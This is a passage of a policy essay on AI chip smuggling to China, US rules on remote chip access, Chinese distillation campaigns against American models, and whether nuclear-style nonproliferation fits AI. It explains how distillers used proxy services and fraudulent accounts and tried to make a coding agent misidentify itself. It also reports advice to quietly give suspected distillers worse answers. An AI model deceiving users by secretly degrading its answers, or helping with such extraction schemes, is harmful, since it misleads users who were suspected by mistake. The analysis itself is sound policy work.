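|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 2024–25 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers in China | 2024–25 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |

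The combined median would be about a third of China's total AI compute and about as much as xAI had at the time. It would also exceed China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents.

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI used much of their method for its dealer-based estimate. The supply-side figure also depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

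Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went. If they never reached China, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents.

Customs records offer a more independent check. According to a September 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trading partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons, and servers do not always contain restricted chips. Still, smugglers would create a gap like this if they shipped servers through Malaysia and misdescribed them on the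 way out.

Some of the chips bypass dealers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions as one of three likely routes.

### Nvidia's answer and the response in Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). That explanation is partly fair, since other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers and resell them, but Nvidia also supplied Megaspeed directly.

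Jensen Huang said Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof that it smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators also asked Jensen Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denied giving her sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy.

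Whether Nvidia should have known depends partly on what the government told it. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Congress is considering further chip controls, but it may also need to pay for enforcing the existing ones. CNAS (2025) found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had taken on more responsibilities while its enforcement budget shrank in real terms.

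### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its foreign branches, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips, and American rules generally allowed it to let Chinese customers use them over the internet. Some Chinese developers carried their training data to Southeast Asia on physical drives, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

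Politicians called this a loophole, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close it, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Commerce Department acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

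According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

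"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which comes to roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers have delivered.

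The limit applies to all of a data centre's customers from these countries combined, and it counts sites that share work over a network as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites. This would make it harder to train one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but would matter much less for running a finished model. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows, so a customer could try to hide its identity by using a front company.

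The case for not restricting chip rentals is that the owner keeps the chips and can cut off a customer. American officials cannot cut off a server that smugglers have delivered to China, and some companies that lose their rented chips may turn to smugglers. But a developer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained, and renting spares it the risk and mark-up of buying smuggled chips.

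In the same rule, the department formally cancelled most of a January 2025 regulation that it had already stopped enforcing. This removed the export-control category that the regulation had created for AI model weights.

### How distillation works

A developer that has chips but lags in technique can learn from a rival's finished model. In its simplest form, distillation takes four steps:

1. The developer writes thousands of tasks in an area where its own model is weak, such as fixing faults in software.
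2. It sends the tasks to the stronger model and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model on the rest. For each token in a saved answer, the training adjusts the weights so that the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

After enough examples, the weaker model also tends to answer tasks it has not seen much as the stronger model would. The developer can ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning, so that the weaker model learns the method as well as the result. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers, and use the grades as rewards in training.

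Distillation is often legitimate. Developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and researchers distil models that others have published. American developers object when rivals distil their models without permission, using false accounts to get around limits on who may use a model and for what purpose.

That breaks the developer's terms of use, but it is less clear which law it breaks. Just Security's article notes that nobody has settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and suggests that laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better. American developers are also in an awkward position to complain because, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out, authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

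### Anthropic's account

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | Shared payment methods; accounts traced to particular researchers |
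| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, interpreting images | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools | Timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths.

The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which hold large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent slight variations of the same request tens of thousands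 of times.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and in the same post it again argued for export controls on chips. Outsiders cannot check its account data, but other developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect its models' answers, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. None of the three Chinese companies had responded when TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusations.

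### The American government's accusations

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 22 April, a House committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

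The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a more detailed advisory on 8 September. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account. The agencies judged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their AI development. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists many of the specific claims, including that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model and that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

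The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they did not accuse it of directing them and published no direct evidence that it had. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

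DeepSeek became famous for its V3 and R1 models and for a reported training cost of under $6 million. The agencies called that figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. But most of the American models on their list, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it can only have used them for later versions. The evidence that DeepSeek used distillation for the original R1 is thinner. It includes a report that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

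The agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. This would spoil the distillers' training data and make it hard for them to tell which of their accounts had been detected. Customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers, and they would not know to appeal.

### How much capability the answers carry

Kratsios conceded in his April memo that distilled models may not fully match the originals, though they can look competitive on selected tests at much lower cost, according to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*. The three agencies went further in September, saying that distillation had helped Chinese companies narrow the performance gap. Neither statement says by how much. Just Security's article, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly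 measure how much any one campaign added. They would need to compare the model with a version trained without the American answers, which only the Chinese developer could make.

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account produced 1,000 tokens, Claude's answers totaled 16 billion tokens. Developers train large models on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so Claude's answers would be less than 0.2% of that amount. The Chinese models must have learned most of their general knowledge elsewhere. But developers use much less data in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason through a problem or use software tools. The three companies sought these abilities, and good examples for teaching them are scarce.

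The answers are also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good commercial model, 16 billion tokens would cost $240,000. If the exchanges were ten times as long, they would cost $2.4 million, and proxy services often charge less than the official price. Adding the cost of the data would therefore not change DeepSeek's reported training cost much. The larger saving comes from not having to repeat research that the American developers had already paid for.

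The companies evidently thought the answers were valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. This doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

Distillation gives a recipient less than stolen weights would. The distiller can collect only what the developer's filters let through, so a model that refuses questions about biological weapons will not supply good answers to copy. The distiller also needs its own chips, a fairly capable model to start from, and engineers who can use the data. Most terrorist groups therefore could not distill a model themselves, but they could use one later, because several of the accused companies publish their weights for anyone to download. The distilled model also may not inherit the original's safeguards.

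### Khan's methods in the newer trades

The people who smuggle chips and resell access use several of the methods that A.Q. Khan's network used for centrifuge parts.

| | Khan's network | Chips | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front companies | Trading companies in Dubai | A Southeast Asian company that allegedly bought servers for Chinese users | Proxy services with thousands of false accounts |
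| Transshipment | Through Dubai and South Africa | Through Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Through cloud providers and resellers that remove identifying data |
| Dual-use goods | Steel tubes, magnets, pressure gauges | Chips that serve any AI project | Requests that resemble ordinary office work or programming |
| Penalties | From fines to a little over seven years in prison | Supermicro case undecided; resale legal in China | Mostly closed accounts |

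In all three trades, front companies and indirect routes keep sellers and officials from seeing the whole deal. Restricted chips in China can sell for 50 to 100% more than the manufacturer charges, a bigger mark-up than Khan's agents usually paid. Profits like that will attract new middlemen when the police arrest the old ones.

The nuclear comparison is weaker for dual-use goods. An expert who examined one of Khan's centrifuge parts might have realized that its stated use was false. But a smuggled H200 is identical to a legal one, and only its destination makes the sale a crime. Inspectors therefore have to keep track of chips after the sale, as Nvidia tried to do at Megaspeed. With model outputs, the only thing to inspect is the pattern of requests.

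Chip smugglers may yet face harsher penalties than Khan's partners did. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of a large American company, which should worry other executives. Distillers have had less to fear. Just Security's article describes the consequences they can expect as "near-zero", and prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

The biggest difference is the customers. Khan sold to governments that were hiding weapons programmes, whereas most of the companies accused of distillation are large, have well-known products and advertise what their models can do. This openness helped Anthropic identify them, since it could compare suspicious accounts with product launch dates and employees' profiles. It also lets the United States threaten them, for example with losing access to American suppliers and investors. But China could retaliate by restricting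 exports of minerals that American industry needs, which Libya could not have done.

Unlike Libya, these customers can also use what they get almost immediately. Chinese AI developers already have skilled engineers and working models, so they can use extra chips or a few billion tokens of good model outputs in their next round of training.

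## Whether nuclear-style nonproliferation can work for AI

Stolen weights, departing researchers, smuggled chips and copied answers can each carry an AI capability to people its developer meant to exclude. Governments could try to block these routes, as they have long tried to stop the spread of fissile material. They could also assume that the capability will spread anyway and prepare for attacks that use it. Which they should prioritize depends a good deal on how soon other developers would reach the same capability without a leak.

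### The case for restricting access

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, but they do not expect to keep them from China. They call security that could withstand a superpower implausible, partly because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing those researchers would hurt the companies more than it would protect them. They rely on deterrence to restrain rival powers, since each could sabotage the other's AI projects if those projects became too threatening.

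One proposal for keeping advanced chips from terrorists would require sellers to have a licence naming the chips and the buyer. Inspectors would check that the chips were still where the records put them, using tamper-evident cameras like those that nuclear inspectors use. Unlike uranium, chips can also report their location. By timing signals from several known points, a chip can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and its built-in software could shut it down if it were in the wrong country.

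Companies would guard model weights against well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to publish them on principle. Governments would agree that nobody may publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Developers of models that the public can use would check customers' identities before helping them with hazardous biology, and the law would presume these developers partly responsible if someone used their models to cause great harm.

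Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize chips because they are physical and because compute predicts what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. That is good evidence that a group with no chips will not train a frontier model. It is weaker evidence about how a developer with somewhat fewer chips than its rivals will do, because better techniques can make up part of the difference.

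### The case for preparing instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world slowly, reject most of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and even a very expensive training run costs little by a state's standards. As training gets cheaper, more groups can afford it, so governments would have to watch more people every year and impose harsher rules to get the same result.

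They also think restrictions could make things worse. If most software relies on a few permitted models, one flaw exposes all of it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s. A government that counts on keeping model weights secret may have no other defenses ready when they leak.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means limiting the harm an attack or accident can do. Security teams can use AI to find and fix flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids run. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. These measures work whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded one or used none. They divide such policies into four groups and think three would help however AI develops. The fourth includes encouraging open-weight models, and they concede that this could make it harder to control a superintelligence,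 an AI far better than people at almost everything. If AI were heading toward superintelligence, they say, nonproliferation might even be necessary.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares AI directly with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and some military force, and governments could enforce it to a degree because a bomb needs material that is hard to get. The paper sees no equivalent for AI. It also asks supporters of restrictions where they would stop, for example whether they would limit researchers' movements between countries. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

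Hendrycks and colleagues agree with critics that nonproliferation cannot last, but they make a good case that it can give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since a short delay can let defenders use a new model first. But they argue that if restrictions can delay the spread by only a few months, governments should put most of their effort into preparing.

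The weakness in that reply is that governments seldom prepare, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict one company with an order. Kapoor and Narayanan hope to fix ordinary policymaking, but that is a lot to expect at the pace AI is developing. Restrictions also need competent government, however, and the agency that enforces American chip controls has been short of money.

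Both sides can cite events from the autumn of 2026. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and built successful attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Guarding American weights would not have prevented this, and faster updates would help. But the test also shows that attackers can sometimes use AI sooner than defenders can.

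October also brought a wave of newly disclosed software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. But he takes the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were patching more software.

Restrictions make more sense for biology than for hacking. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, all of which governments can make harder to get. These requirements are a real obstacle, as Khan's customers found with centrifuges, but nobody knows how much of that obstacle a good enough AI tutor could remove.

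### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The usual criticisms of the analogy are that AI has uses throughout the economy, that inspectors can't easily monitor software, that private companies develop most of it, and that the technology changes too fast. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas few doubted the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

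Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences because it supplies ready-made concepts such as deterrence, shows which failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Many of the works consider an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, for example, and most conclude that copying it directly would not work.

This is a modest defence of the analogy. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case, so her sample favours people who thought such cases worth examining. The lessons they draw are also mostly about what would fail, which gives little support for treating chips like uranium. That argument requires chips and uranium to share the properties that make control possible.

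| Property | Fissile material | AI capability | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible | Almost free for weights and methods | One leak can supply any number of users |
| Detecting a loss | A careful inventory shows it | Nothing is missing afterwards | The owner has to catch the copying itself |
| Physical bottleneck | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chips, which also serve every other AI project | Officials can track chips but not the models already trained on them |
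| Speed of obsolescence | Usable for decades or longer | Months at the frontier | Secrets need protection for less time, but protection also achieves less |
| Who holds it | Mainly states | A few companies, and anyone who downloads open weights | Governments depend on private firms |
| Civilian value | Small for HEU | Very large | Few countries will agree to go without |

The civilian value of frontier AI gets less attention than the ease of copying it, but may be as large an obstacle to nonproliferation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. They could still have nuclear power, because most reactors run on uranium that is useless in a bomb. A country can't make the same promise about frontier AI without giving up much of the civilian benefit, because the same model that writes business software can also find security flaws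 in it.

The two sides disagree most about the physical bottleneck. Chips are a real constraint, and they are unevenly distributed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet Chinese developers are only a few months behind on most tests. A shortage of chips seems to limit how widely a country can use AI more than how good its best model is.

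### How quickly others catch up

Guarding frontier AI won't preserve a lead if rivals can reproduce the work. Ease of reproduction is the most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons, which only nine states have some eighty years after the first test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grew as time passed without a better open-weight model. Several earlier releases were between 71 and 130 days behind when they appeared.

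Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index. In cybersecurity, which is more relevant to leaks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in October. The undated *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

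All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its real lead is three months longer than the published one.

The lag would also presumably be longer without leaks. American agencies accuse the makers of both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 of distillation, and smugglers have supplied a good part of China's chips. Ergo's 177-day lag might indicate how much longer the lag would be without leaks, since the agencies did not accuse Amazon, but Amazon differs from Moonshot in too many other ways for the comparison to show much.

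Rivals do catch up, but leaks account for some unknown share of their speed, so the claim that they catch up without any leak is partly unproven. Even if the lag doubled to a year without leaks, it would be far shorter than the nine years Pakistan took to get a stolen centrifuge design working in a full plant.

### What four months are worth

The lag between a model's release and the arrival of an equally good open-weight model limits what a thief can gain. Suppose someone steals a model on the day of its release, and an open-weight equivalent appears six months later. If the thief needs two months to put the stolen copy to use, the theft gives a four-month advantage over waiting for the free one. That advantage changes a lot with the assumed lag and setup time.

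| Situation | Wait for an open model | Time to use the stolen one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Three-month lag, as in Raschka's general measure | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Thief has chips and staff ready | 6 months | A few days | Almost 6 months |
| Thief takes the model three months before release | 9 months | 2 months | 7 months |

For most purposes, the temporary lead gained by stealing a frontier model isn't worth the trouble. A model stolen by a competitor would soon be outdated, and a criminal who can get a similar model for free a few months later has little reason to break into a guarded data centre.

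A four-month lead matters when defenders would use that time to protect themselves. If a new model can find flaws in thousands of programs, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain those programs. Someone who steals the model can attack before they finish, while someone who waits for the open version will find many of the flaws fixed. The lead would also matter in a war or a crisis, when a government may need an advantage for only a few weeks.

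AI research is another exception, at least if models come to do most of it. A state with enough chips could use a stolen model to build a better one, so part of the advantage would remain after the stolen model became obsolete. A state whose spy had lasting access to a developer's systems could also take every new model as it appeared. It would then stay four months ahead of everyone who relies on open weights.

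Finally, the sum assumes that the open model will have the same dangerous skills, but its developer may remove some of them. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Outsiders could not check this when Moonshot announced it, and people who download the weights may be able to train the skill back in. But if reducing skills this way works and other developers do it too, a thief who wants the missing skill can no longer just wait for an open model, and guarding the original weights becomes more valuable.

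### Restricting the research itself

If rivals can catch up by doing their own research, governments that want to stop them would have to restrict the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted such an agreement with help from colleagues there. That agreement would bind the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up, so it goes well beyond nonproliferation.

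Nuclear-style nonproliferation would be difficult for AI mainly because useful experiments can be small. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have made about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with no more computing capacity than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. The American rule on renting chips abroad starts at about 760 H100s in one data centre, some 95 times as many. Inspectors have still not seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared, so inspectors would have a poor chance of finding a hidden server.

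Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, however, and testing them properly takes far more chips. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the training code run on large, declared clusters. A team that used a secretly discovered method there would reveal it to the inspectors. There are also fairly few people to watch, probably tens of thousands worldwide.

He lists 28 measures in all, many with precedents elsewhere:

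- Governments could reward whistleblowers. An American financial regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at every power plant since 1978.
- Countries could demand inspections at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows this at any site, though no member has ever used the right.
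- AI systems could read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect its other secrets.

Some of these measures could start quickly, but methods for checking what chips are doing still need a lot of development. Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre, and that it will get harder as AI takes over more of the research. A hidden project now needs both chips and rare experts, who may reveal it. Later it may need only the chips and a capable model. He guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even 1% could be dangerous if it were all in one well-equipped secret project.

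### What an AI version of Nunn-Lugar would pay for

The United States paid to secure Soviet weapons because it would have suffered from their theft too. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same reasoning could lead Washington to urge China to safeguard its AI chips. They give the idea only a few sentences and do not say what a programme would fund.

American money would matter less than it did in the 1990s, when Russia could not pay its guards, because China can afford security for its own data centres. The money would help more in countries that host or trade in chips but have little reason to police them. It could pay for inspectors, chip inventories and better customs records there. It could also help universities and small developers that hold capable models but have few security staff.

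To win over a rival, the United States would probably have to offer technology. Two proposals that Hatz reviews take this approach. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have members regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stay out. It is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of countries in return for rules on its use. Sharing technology also risks leaking it, as Canada learned from India's use of a Canadian reactor.

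A rival will reject a nonproliferation agreement that looks like a way to keep it behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Boudreaux, as summarised by Hatz, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. China may see American chip controls as a similar attempt to preserve American dominance.

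Security help also requires trust, because it can reveal how the giver's own systems work. Ding, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that simple techniques were easier to share than complex ones. For AI, that favours publishing general designs, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, over sending engineers into each other's data centres. RAND and the SL5 Task Force already publish such designs, which Chinese developers can read.

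The plan Hendrycks and colleagues propose for restraining China depends on each side being able to spy on and sabotage the other's projects, so the United States would not want to make Chinese data centres impenetrable. They therefore aim only for security against terrorists and insiders. China might accept help on those terms, since it has no more interest than the United States in letting terrorists build a pathogen.

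But several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and better security achieves little if a company releases its model a few weeks later. With these companies, an agreement on which skills to test for and remove before publication would achieve more than any security measure. Moonshot's decision to remove skills from its model suggests that at least one of them sees a reason to do this, although it may have been trying to avoid American sanctions as much as attacks.
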